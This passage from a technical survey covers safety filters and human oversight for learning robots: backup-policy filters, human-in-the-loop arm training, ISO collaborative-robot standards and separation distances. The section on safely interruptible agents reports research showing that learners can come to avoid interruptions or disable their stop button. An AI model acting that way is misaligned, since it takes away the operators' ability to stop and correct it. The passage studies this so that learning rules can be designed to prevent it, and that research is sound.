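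Braking may no longer be a valid backup when road friction drops. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a highway on which the grip suddenly falls, and the vehicle learns the new value only when it reaches the slippery stretch. The method therefore checks several backup policies in parallel. Full braking can also be ambiguous when a car has more grip under the wheels on one side than on the other, as in *Braking within Barriers* (2025). Braking as hard as possible on both sides can make the car unstable, while reducing the force on one side lengthens the stop.

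Other filters accept a small probability of failure. Liao and Yang (2026), in *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles*, measure how the vehicle's body responds instead of relying on an accurate friction estimate, and limit the average risk in the worst cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* learns the model from data and counts a state as recoverable if the backup would succeed with high probability. The small failure probabilities add up over time. If each check carries a 0.01% risk and the filter makes ten checks a second, the sum of the risks reaches 100% in under 17 minutes. The true risk may be much lower, but the sum provides no guarantee beyond that point.

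### SAFTER

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) built a backup filter into the training of a learner that steers a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, around obstacles. Ten times a second, the learner proposes a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. A separate controller, which no longer learns, moves the legs to match the requested motion.

The backup quickly reduces the commanded speeds to zero. SAFTER predicts this stop over four seconds and, at 20 moments, checks the robot's clearance from the obstacle points measured by 120 laser beams, for a total of 2,400 checks. It also checks the robot's present clearance, whether the robot ends in a state where it can stay safe, and whether the commands are within their limits.

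Handling all these conditions separately would be slow, so SAFTER combines them into one number with a smooth version of the minimum:

$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \log \sum_i e^{-\kappa c_i}$$

Each c_i is the margin on one condition, and a larger κ brings h closer to the smallest margin. Since h is never above the smallest margin, every condition holds whenever h is zero or more. SAFTER applies this formula in stages, then uses the result as a barrier function. This leaves a single linear constraint on the command, a·u + b ≥ 0, where a and b depend on the robot's present state. A direct formula gives the smallest correction:

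$$u^* = u + a\,\frac{\max(0,\ -(a \cdot u + b))}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

If the proposed command u satisfies the constraint, the correction is zero. In SAFTER, u is an intermediate command that the robot's actual command follows with a short lag.

The filter takes 2.5 ms to make a decision, compared with 30.5 ms for a version that keeps all the conditions separate. For a batch of 100 robots, the filter still takes 2.5 ms, while the other version takes 2.5 seconds. This difference matters in training, which used 256 simulated robots at once.

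Cinun and Hu tested the trained robots in simulation, with the filters running, on three maps not used in training. One resembled the training maps, another had narrower passages, and the third had obstacles of new sizes and shapes and even tighter gaps. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Filter | Similar map | Narrower passages | New obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
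| Checks present clearance only | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| Checks the backup, uses a numerical optimiser | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from checking the backup. The version with a numerical optimiser uses the same check as SAFTER and does slightly better on two of the three maps, though SAFTER takes less than half as long per decision.

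On a real Go2 robot, SAFTER reached the goal in 73.3% of 30 trials on one course and 76.7% of 30 on another. The best of the other methods tested on the robot succeeded 63.3% and 16.7% of the time.

On the hardest simulated map, the other 38.6% of SAFTER's runs ended with the robot hitting an obstacle, falling or touching the boundary wall, although the filter was active throughout. Cinun and Hu's safety theorem covers a simplified model of the robot that moves continuously among the obstacles in the current scan. It doesn't cover hidden or moving obstacles, sensor noise, what happens between checks, or legs that fail to follow the commands. Such leg failures could matter a great deal, because the model assumes that the robot stops within about 25 cm at the top commanded speed of 2 m/s.

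Another experiment shows how much the results depended on the learner. SAFTER's learner normally accounts for the filter's corrections when it updates its policy. Cinun and Hu trained a version that ignored the corrections in its updates but kept the same filter running. On the hardest map, its success rate fell to 6.2%, and all the other runs ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the wall. If the theorem's assumptions had held, the filter would have prevented the collisions with obstacles however badly the learner chose.

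## Where does the learning take place, and what does being overruled teach the machine?

The SAFTER robot failed far more often when its training did not account for the filter's corrections. How well a safeguard works therefore depends partly on how the machine was trained. Training can take place in a simulator, on recorded data, or on the real machine while a person or a filter supervises it.

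| Place of learning | What a mistake can damage | What the agent may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nothing | Whatever the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Recorded data | Nothing | How to get out of situations that nobody recorded |
| Real machine under supervision | The machine, its parts and people nearby | What happens in the situations that the supervisor always prevents |

Many projects combine these. SOOPER's race car, for example, started with a policy from a simulator and improved it on the track.

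### Thousands of simulated robots

Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company taught its two-legged Figure 02 robot to walk. Its engineers ran thousands of simulated copies at once, all controlled by one neural network. At normal speed, 4,000 copies would gather about 1.4 years of walking in three hours. The reward favoured keeping to the commanded speed, saving power, staying up when pushed, and moving like recorded examples of human walking.

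No simulator matches the real robot exactly, so Figure's engineers gave each simulated copy slightly different physical properties, a method called domain randomization. They also varied the terrain and motor response, and made the copies trip, slip and recover from shoves. A policy that works on all the copies is more likely to work on the real robot. On the real robot, a separate controller uses torque feedback about a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the simulated motors.

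Figure reports that the policy worked on the real robots without further training, and that ten of them walked with the same network. This is a company statement with videos, and it does not include the number of falls or hours walked. Figure also acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots.

The remaining difference between simulation and reality is the sim-to-real gap. Randomization covers only the properties that engineers thought to vary, within the ranges they chose. If the simulated floors have friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0, the policy has not been trained on a patch of oil where the coefficient is 0.1. A wider range would include the oil, but a single policy must work across the whole range, so it may become too cautious on dry concrete. A simulator that contains no trailing cables or people who grab the robot's arm cannot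 prepare the policy for either.

Contact between parts is another common source of error. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit window units into wall openings with 2 mm to spare on each side. A person took over when the window was about to jam. After three hours of training, including 12 to 15 minutes of human supervision, the robot seated every window. The simulation varied the friction and the window's position, but real openings also deviate from their plans. Jin and colleagues do not present the results as a guarantee for building sites.

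### Twenty demonstrations per task

Recorded data come from the real machine, so they reflect real friction and real camera images. The two arms on the motor line in Pohang learned largely from such data. But skilled people seldom make the mistakes a robot needs to recover from, so the data show few recoveries.

In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a large robot model that already had general training and trained it further on 20 demonstrations of each of five tasks. It then picked an eggplant out of a group of objects in 95% of test runs, but pressed a computer memory module into its slot in only 10%. The demonstrations did not cover the small corrections that a slightly misaligned module needs. The model's average success rate across the five tasks was 54%, and reinforcement learning on the real arm, with human help, raised it to 81%.

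### Learning on a real arm with a person ready to take over

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed HIL-SERL, the method that reached 81%, for tasks such as fitting a timing belt and assembling a computer motherboard (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*). Training begins with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The engineers train an image classifier to recognise success, and the agent receives a reward only when the classifier detects it. The arm then practises while an operator watches. If the arm goes wrong, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the gripper in any direction, and later hands control back.

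HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience, one for demonstrations and one for practice. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniIntervene++* that human corrections go into both. The learner draws half of each training batch from each store. If the demonstration store holds 2,000 steps and the practice store 18,000, the learner revisits each demonstration step nine times as often as each practice step. It estimates the value of every action from the rewards that followed, rather than simply copying the corrections, so it can find better actions than the operator's.

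Besides the operator, the arm's low-level controller also provides protection. Luo and colleagues wanted it to be safe even if the agent chose random actions. For tasks involving contact, it moves the arm as if a spring were pulling it towards a target position, and limits how far the target can be from the arm. For example, with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 cm, the spring force cannot exceed 10 newtons, whatever the agent requests. For fast movements, such as flipping an object in a pan, Luo and colleagues commanded forces directly instead.

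They report nearly perfect success on almost all their tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, the resulting policies worked 1.8 times as fast as policies that imitated the same amount of human data. Other researchers have obtained lower success rates with HIL-SERL on their own tasks, including the 81% above.

The main cost is the operator's time. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, a person controlled the arm for 34.3% of all training steps. Much of this help was for attempts that were harmless but getting nowhere. UniIntervene therefore trains a second model to recognise a lack of progress. It estimates the value V of the current attempt, from 0 at the start to 1 at success, and calculates a risk score:

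$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma_r^{\,i}\,\big(\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\big)$$

ΔV is the change in value over one step, ε is the progress expected per step, and K is the number of recent steps considered. The factor γ_r gives older steps less weight. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the value has been stuck at 0.3 for ten steps. Without γ_r, the score is 0.7 × 10 × 0.02, or 0.14. If the value were stuck at 0.9, the score would be only 0.02. One bad step has little effect, which is useful because a robot often has to back away from a part before trying again.

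When the score is high enough, UniIntervene searches its memory for a similar failure that a person corrected. It retrieves a good state that the arm reached later in that attempt, and a recovery policy steers the arm towards a similar state. This reduced the steps under human control to 14.6% of the total, 57% fewer than with HIL-SERL. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 test runs per task, that is only seven more successes in 100 runs, which could easily be chance. In a later comparison by largely the same group, on a slightly different set of five tasks, the two methods had the same success rate.

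| Method | First comparison: success | First comparison: human control | Later comparison: success | Later comparison: human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | not tested | not tested | 89.7% | 0.8% |

UniIntervene++ learns during training when to use two automatic helpers. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other runs a programmed sequence of movements. Good help can hide how little the agent has learned, so the system regularly makes the agent work without help. These unassisted periods grow longer after repeated successes and shorter after a safety failure.

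The systems saved labour, but neither comparison measured collisions or damage, so the results don't show that the arms became safer. Both systems still rely on a person to stop dangerous movements, so an operator must watch every step, even when they have to act in under 1% of them.

### How consistent are human corrections?

The same person doesn't always intervene at the same moment when shown the same failure. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 17 cm in a third of a second, so a person with a SpaceMouse is poor protection against a fast collision.

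GAINS subtracts 1 point for the step just before a takeover and gives 10 for success. Because takeovers are timed inconsistently, the same movement is sometimes penalized and sometimes not. GAINS therefore estimates a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. During training, it compares several candidate actions and picks the one with the best returns in the lower part of its range. For example, it would choose an action that always returns 4 over one that returns 10 or 0 with equal chance, even though the second has a higher average.

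GAINS reached over 90% success on two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, after 35 to 60 minutes of training. This figure is an average over three runs and covers only the last ten training episodes of each, but any episode with human help counted as a failure. In a simulated box-arranging task, the cautious choice of actions prevented an average of 28 safety violations during training.

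The corrections also vary in quality. Zhao, Jin and colleagues found in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) that people act consistently when picking up an object but much less consistently in high-precision movements. Their learner has to stay close to the human action where people are consistent but can depart from it elsewhere. It reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed.

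### Production lines

All of these arms learned in laboratories. AgiBot's pilot with Longcheer Technology used reinforcement learning on a running production line, but the account comes from the company's own announcement. AgiBot's researchers measured the success rate of their 16 robots on other tasks, so it is not evidence about that line.

The measured results from Pohang, Erlangen and the elevator-parts factory come from machines that did not explore while they worked. To judge whether exploration on a running line is safe, a manufacturer would need to know how many parts the robots damaged while learning, how often staff stepped in, and what limited the robots' speed and force.

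### Which action goes into the log

Suppose an arm proposes to press a housing into its fixture at 40 mm/s. A safety filter reduces this to 10 mm/s, and the housing goes in undamaged. If the log pairs the good result with the proposed 40 mm/s, the agent learns that pressing fast is harmless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends training the critic, the part of the learner that estimates the value of actions, on the action the machine carried out.

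Storing the corrected action doesn't suit every algorithm. On-policy algorithms make the current policy's own choices more or less likely depending on the results. They must therefore store the proposed action, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training*. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, so they can store either action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which compared these options experimentally, also advises against storing the corrected action unless the algorithm is off-policy.

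When the log records the proposed action, the agent in effect learns to operate a machine that includes the filter. A request for 40 mm/s does produce gentle pressing on that machine. What the agent learns becomes wrong only if someone removes the filter or changes its settings. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy learns from the proposed actions, and a separate model of the machine learns from the executed ones.

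Correction also hides differences between bad proposals. If the filter turns requests for 20, 40 and 80 mm/s all into 10, they have identical results, and the agent cannot tell which was closest to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

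With α at 0.01, the agent loses 1 point for requesting 20 mm/s, 9 points for 40 and 49 points for 80. It now has an incentive to request lower speeds, even though the housing was never in danger. In the experiments in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a penalty for corrections gave the best results.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Sometimes the agent should not adapt to being overruled. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore averages at most 0.5 per step, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes from outside. An agent might also learn to disable the button that stops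 it.

They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, interruptions don't change what it learns to do when left alone. Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning rule. Q-learning, an off-policy method, updates its estimate of the value of action a in state s as follows:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here α is the learning rate, and using the maximum amounts to assuming that the agent will take the best action in the next state s′. Sarsa, an on-policy method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if an interruption forces it.

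Suppose continuing through a doorway is worth 10, stopping there is worth 2, and an operator stops the robot there half the time. Without discounting, Q-learning values reaching the doorway at 10, while Sarsa values it at about 6. If another route is worth 8, a robot using Sarsa learns to avoid the doorway, but one using Q-learning doesn't. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also showed how to repair Sarsa by updating with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

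The proof has conditions that are hard to meet on a physical machine. The agent has to try every action in every state repeatedly, and must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. The stop button must also fail sometimes, or the agent could never learn what happens when it isn't interrupted. The chance of failure shrinks over time, but under one of the proposed schedules it can still be one in ten on the hundredth visit to a state. That may be acceptable if the robot would only get wet, but not if its arm is about to crush someone's hand.

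In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the analysis to other kinds of override. The repaired Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is still on-policy, so whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not determine whether it adapts to them. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward adapt to overrides, and may learn to avoid or defeat them. However, an agent that ignores overrides also fails to learn to avoid damaging its own motors, since a damaged motor changes its actions in the same way as an override.

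If the log records the action the agent proposed, the agent learns the override as part of its environment, and even Q-learning takes it into account. This is useful when the override comes from a permanent filter, but not when it comes from an operator who will eventually leave. GAINS deliberately penalizes takeovers so that the agent learns to avoid them, which is sensible when a takeover means that the arm made a mistake. The same penalty would teach the warehouse robot to avoid the rain, and would favor any agent that found a way to block takeovers.

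### Training with the filter switched on

If the filter will stay in place, the agent can train with it from the start. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small real drone along a set path with a safety filter. A policy trained without the filter followed the path poorly because it had not learned how the filter would respond. Such a policy may repeatedly push against a limit while the filter pushes back, which makes the machine jerk. A policy trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and accurately. However, an agent trained with a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it.

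Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train the filter and the task policy together but give them different goals. A safety critic learns to predict the worst harm that will follow an action, assuming that the machine then does its best to limit harm:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\Big\}$$

The harm h is positive when the machine breaks a safety limit. The filter is a neural network that changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm at or below zero. If no action can keep it there, the filter aims for the least harm. The task policy learns only from the task reward, but all its actions pass through the filter first.

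To see whether this matters, the researchers also trained a version of the task policy without the filter, then added the filter for testing. One test used a simulated car that earns reward by driving in a circle, and the other used a point that accelerates along a line.

| Simulated test | Filter in training: reward | Filter in training: safe runs | No filter in training: reward | No filter in training: safe runs |
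|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 19.2 | 100% | 9.0 | 98.4% |
| Point on a line | −220.6 | 100% | −230.5 | 97.5% |

Leaving the filter out of training reduced the car's reward by more than half. Safety fell only slightly, and with only three training runs per version, the drop may be partly chance. The researchers suggest that safety fell because a policy that has not adapted to the filter proposes more unsafe actions, and the resulting data makes it harder to train the filter.

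They also simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints walking near an area that represented a person. With the filter, the robot stayed out of the area in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.4% without it, and kept 97% of the reward. The robot learned to fall away from the person when a strong push meant it could not both stay upright and stay clear. A real Unitree G1 humanoid did the same in demonstrations, but the researchers did not measure how often it failed. The filter is a learned approximation, so it has no formal guarantee.

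In theory, training through a filter need not reduce performance. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available to the agent. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended this argument to contests between two robots. In its game, two four-legged robots each tried to reach the other's end of a small field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. In simulation, robots that used the same filter in training and in play beat those trained with eight other safe-learning methods. However, a filter that relies on one backup manoeuvre also blocks some safe actions, and the agent can only learn to do without them.

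FAITH's reward contains no term for safety, so training does not discourage the task policy from proposing unsafe actions that the filter corrects without hurting task performance. A factory that used such a policy would have to stop the robot whenever the filter failed. A penalty for corrections would make the policy itself safer, but the designer would again have to choose the size of the penalty.

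## How can a learning robot arm work beside people?

An arm bolted to a factory floor can stop in almost any position, which gives it an advantage over a car or a walking robot. Factories relied on this long before robots could learn. They keep people away from the moving arm, stop it before anyone can reach it, or limit how hard it can hit. None of these safeguards depends on how the arm chooses its movements, so they can also protect people from an arm that is still learning and making poor choices.

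### Fences and protective stops

The oldest safeguard is a fence with an interlock, a switch that cuts the robot's power when someone opens the gate. A learning arm has plenty of freedom to explore behind the fence because, with no people inside, it can damage only itself and the objects around it. But production stops whenever someone opens the gate to bring in material, which would happen every 12 to 15 minutes on the motor line in Pohang.

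People also get past fences. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, died in 1981. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada hopped over it, accidentally started the arm, and was crushed. In 1984, a die-casting machine operator in the United States died in a similar way after crossing a safety rail to clean up scrap metal. He had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

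ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for factory robots. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer delivers it, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the current Part 2 because the safety of working beside a robot depends on the whole application, including whether the arm is carrying a box of paper tissues or a hot metal bolt.

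ISO's definition of a robot application includes the task program. A robot arm that changes its policy therefore changes something engineers assessed when they approved the installation. The factory can freeze the policy before the assessment or enforce limits that keep people safe under any policy.

Most of the rules for shared workspaces come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the specification filled a gap in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. The two main methods are speed and separation monitoring, which stops the arm before contact, and power and force limiting, which allows gentle contact. The standard doesn't cover places open to the public or the driving movements of robots on mobile platforms.

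### How far away must a person be?

Speed and separation monitoring replaces the fence with a distance. A laser scanner or camera measures how close the nearest person is. If the person comes too close, the system triggers a protective stop, an automatic halt after which work can resume. The required distance is

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) explains each term. S_h is how far the person can move before the arm has stopped. S_r is how far the arm moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

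Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 m. The arm covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. With another 0.2 m for reach and sensor errors, the required distance is about 1.1 m.

The table repeats the calculation for other speeds with the same brakes.

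| Speed of the arm | Person's movement | Arm before braking | Arm while braking | Reach and errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.20 m | 2.12 m |

A person may still walk into the arm after it has stopped. The method guarantees only that the arm will be standing still when this happens, the same guarantee Fraichard proposed for cars.

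The reaction time has to be the longest that can occur, including the time the sensors and software need. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* stresses this for systems that detect people with neural networks. If a network usually takes 0.1 seconds but sometimes 0.3, the engineer must use 0.3. In the example, this adds 0.52 m to the required distance, because the person and the arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s during the extra 0.2 seconds.

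In many factories, a laser scanner monitors two fixed areas around the robot. The arm slows when someone enters the outer one, the warning field, and stops when someone enters the inner one, the protective field. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* why the protective field is hard to size. A large field lets the arm move fast, but people walking past keep stopping it. Shrinking the field avoids those stops but forces the arm to move slowly, unless it can brake harder. If a walkway runs 1.5 m from the arm in the example, the arm stops for every passer-by when its field is sized for 2 m/s, and for none when it is sized for 1 m/s.

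Better predictions of how a person will move can prevent some of the stops. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that standard systems halt unnecessarily because they assume a person keeps moving at the same speed. Their barrier function, which they tested on a real arm, also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap between the person and the robot during a worst-case stop.

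### A stopping path always in reserve

A fixed field has to be sized for the arm's fastest movement, even when the arm is moving slowly or away from the person. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) instead checked each movement separately. Their shield let a reinforcement learner control a simulated arm beside a simulated person, starting with its first random action.

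The learner acts five times a second. It receives the arm's position and speed, the goal, and the positions of the person's head and wrists, and it chooses a new target position for the joints. The shield runs 250 times a second. In each cycle of 4 milliseconds, it does the following:

1. It plans the next short piece of the arm's movement, followed by a complete stop along the same path.
2. It encloses the space that each part of the arm could sweep through before stopping in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends.
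3. It puts similar capsules around every place that each part of the person's body could reach in that time, assuming that no joint moves faster than 2 m/s.
4. If none of the arm's capsules meets one of the person's before the arm has stopped, the arm carries out the next piece of movement. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the shield verified earlier.

The arm always has a safe stop available, by the same induction argument as for other safety filters. It can brake up to five times as hard as it normally accelerates. Stopping from the top joint speed of 2 radians per second takes about 0.2 seconds, and in that time a person's hand moving at 2 m/s can travel 0.4 m.

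Frequent checks let the arm work closer to people. If the shield checked only when the learner acts, each approval would have to cover another 0.2 seconds of movement, during which the hand could travel a further 0.4 m. In 4 milliseconds, it can travel only 8 mm.

Thumm and Althoff simulated the person with a recording of someone walking up to the arm's table and working with a wrench. In the first test, the arm had to reach random positions. The learner had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes without the shield and none in 6,000 training episodes with it. Both versions ended up reaching the goal in about 65% of episodes, although the unshielded learner improved slightly faster. In about 10% of the shielded learner's episodes, the person walked into the stationary arm. Most of that learner's other failures happened because the person was blocking the way to the goal.

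In the second test, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unshielded learner collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later, and it did not learn to reach the goal. The shielded learner learned to move around the person. Because collisions ended episodes early, preventing them gave the learner more chances to discover the way around.

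These results come from simulations in which the person never reacted to the arm. Thumm and Althoff varied only where the person stood and when the recording began. The guarantee requires sensors that locate the whole body within a known error, and an arm that follows its planned path exactly. Thumm and Althoff count contact with the stationary arm as a "safe collision", but such contact might not be safe if the gripper held a knife or a hot soldering iron.

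### Contact too weak to injure

Stopping before every possible contact is impractical when a person and an arm work on the same part. Power and force limiting allows the moving arm to touch the person if the force, pressure or energy stays below a limit for the part of the body it might hit. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, list energy limits of 0.49 joules for a hand, 1.6 for the chest and 0.11 for the face, for contact with blunt parts of a robot. The energy is

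$$T = \frac{1}{2} m v^2$$

where v is the arm's speed and m is its effective mass, the part of its mass that acts at the point of contact. The effective mass was about 4.3 kg in one of their tests. At that mass, the arm could touch a hand at up to 0.48 m/s, but a face only at up to 0.23 m/s.

Sharp parts need much lower limits, especially if the arm can trap a hand against a table. Thumm and colleagues use a limit of 0.02 joules for a sharp edge that traps a hand this way, which corresponds to about 0.10 m/s. They therefore criticize the final draft of the current ISO standard for including a simpler rule that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, heavy robots can exceed the force limits, and even light ones can injure people with sharp parts.

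Their SARA shield keeps the stopping path in reserve but permits some contact. It approves a movement if contact is impossible, or if the arm's energy would be low enough in any possible contact. The energy limit depends on whether the person could move away. A sharp edge may hit a free hand with up to 0.375 joules, almost 19 times the limit for an edge that traps the hand. The shield rules out trapping if, for example, the gap between the arm and the table stays wider than the person's hand.

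Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks in the arm's workspace, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated how far the arm would have moved along its path under each safeguard, compared with no safeguard. The table gives the results for a blunt tool.

| Safeguard | Progress compared with no safeguard |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
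| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, assuming that every contact could trap someone | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

The fixed distance did badly because people worked near the arm almost all the time. On a real arm, SARA shield achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last safe moment. The researchers also measured the force when the arm pressed against a certified test device, and no measurement exceeded its limit.

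The arm in these tests followed a fixed path between two points, so the results do not show how a learning arm would perform with the shield. The method accepts paths that change at any time, which a learning arm needs. But Thumm and colleagues assume that people don't actively move into harmful contact. The energy calculation counts only the arm's movement, so a worker who lunges for a falling part could hit the arm harder than the limit allows.

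### 108 motors without a fence

The two arms on the Pohang line, built by the robot maker Neuromeka, used a simpler combination of slowing and stopping. They produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, inserting and soldering three cables in each. They attached 322 of the 324 cables correctly.

The arms' controllers had learned by imitation and did not explore. Kim and colleagues had earlier tried reinforcement learning on the real arms to insert and solder the cables, but they abandoned it because it often settled on poor solutions, needed a lot of human help, and repeatedly damaged the tips of the cables and the soldering iron. Stopping the arms whenever someone came near would not have prevented this damage, since an arm can break a part when nobody is nearby.

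The safety monitor used a 3D laser scanner. Ten times a second, a neural network predicted which parts of the surrounding space contained an obstacle, including parts the scanner could not see. The arms slowed to 70% of normal speed if something was just outside their workspace and stopped if it entered. They resumed work automatically once the space was clear.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much time these interruptions add by applying different safety rules to recordings of 10 motors being made. The conventional rule stopped the arms whenever the scanner detected anything within 0.2 m of the worktable. The times in the table are calculated by applying their percentages to the normal 159 seconds per motor.

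| Safety rule | Added production time | Time per motor | Motors in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowing or stopping | 0% | 159 s | 181 |
| Neuromeka's monitor | 9% | 173 s | 166 |
| Stop zone that grows with the arm's speed | 11% | 176 s | 163 |
| Stop at a fixed distance | 23% | 196 s | 147 |

Ten motors are a small sample, but the whole run averaged about 172 seconds per motor, which is close to the estimate for the monitor.

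The monitor was a research prototype without safety certification, so a factory couldn't simply adopt it to get the 14-point saving over the fixed-distance rule. Kim and colleagues had trained the network partly on recordings without people, to stop it from detecting obstacles that weren't there. Fewer false alarms save time, but a certifier would also need to know how often the network misses a real person.

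The energy calculation for the slowed arms also has gaps. The peak energy was 0.295 joules, below the limit for a hand but well above the limit for a face. Kim and colleagues consider contact with the head unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, and they calculate that slowing the arms to about 43% of normal speed would also meet the limit for the face. But the calculation assumes blunt contact, so it doesn't cover contact with the soldering iron that one of the arms carries.

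The growing stop zone relies on another favourable assumption, that the arm can stop in 0.01 seconds. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses 0.15 seconds, from the data sheet of the UR5, an arm of similar size. At the walking speed of 2 m/s that Kim and colleagues use, the longer stopping time would add 0.28 m to the zone and probably cause more stops.

### Lost production and pressure to relax the rules

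With the fixed-distance rule, the line would make 34 fewer motors in eight hours than with no safety stops. A manager could recover some of them by shrinking the stop zone, raising the reduced speed or switching off a sensor that often gives false alarms. The extra output would appear in the production figures the same day, but the added risk might not become apparent for years.

Neuromeka's engineers started with a conventional distance monitor but replaced it because it stopped the arms too often in the crowded workspace. They analysed the risks and kept an automatic stop for collisions, but a factory that is behind on its orders could relax its rules with less care.

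Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of German system integrators, the companies that install robots, said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can do. The survey doesn't show that these limits lead people to bypass safeguards, and Posch doesn't link the deaths in 1981 and 1984 to production targets.

Factories can reduce unnecessary stops without weakening the certified equipment. Bajrami and colleagues put a camera in two working robot cells and recorded where people went over several shifts. Their software replayed these movements with protective fields of different sizes and weighed the time lost to stops against the time lost to slower movement. In one cell, it recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.74 to 1.44 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. A safety engineer has to check the software's recommendation against the required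 separation, so a camera error cannot by itself make the cell less safe.

Even so, the researchers could persuade only two companies to take part, and both were reluctant to change an approved safety concept because any change requires a new risk assessment. A learning arm could require such changes more often. If it learns to work faster, at 2 m/s, a protective field designed for 1 m/s is about a metre too small. The factory can avoid this by enforcing the speed limit in a separate controller that the learner cannot change.

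## What can a legged robot or a continuous process do instead of stopping at once?

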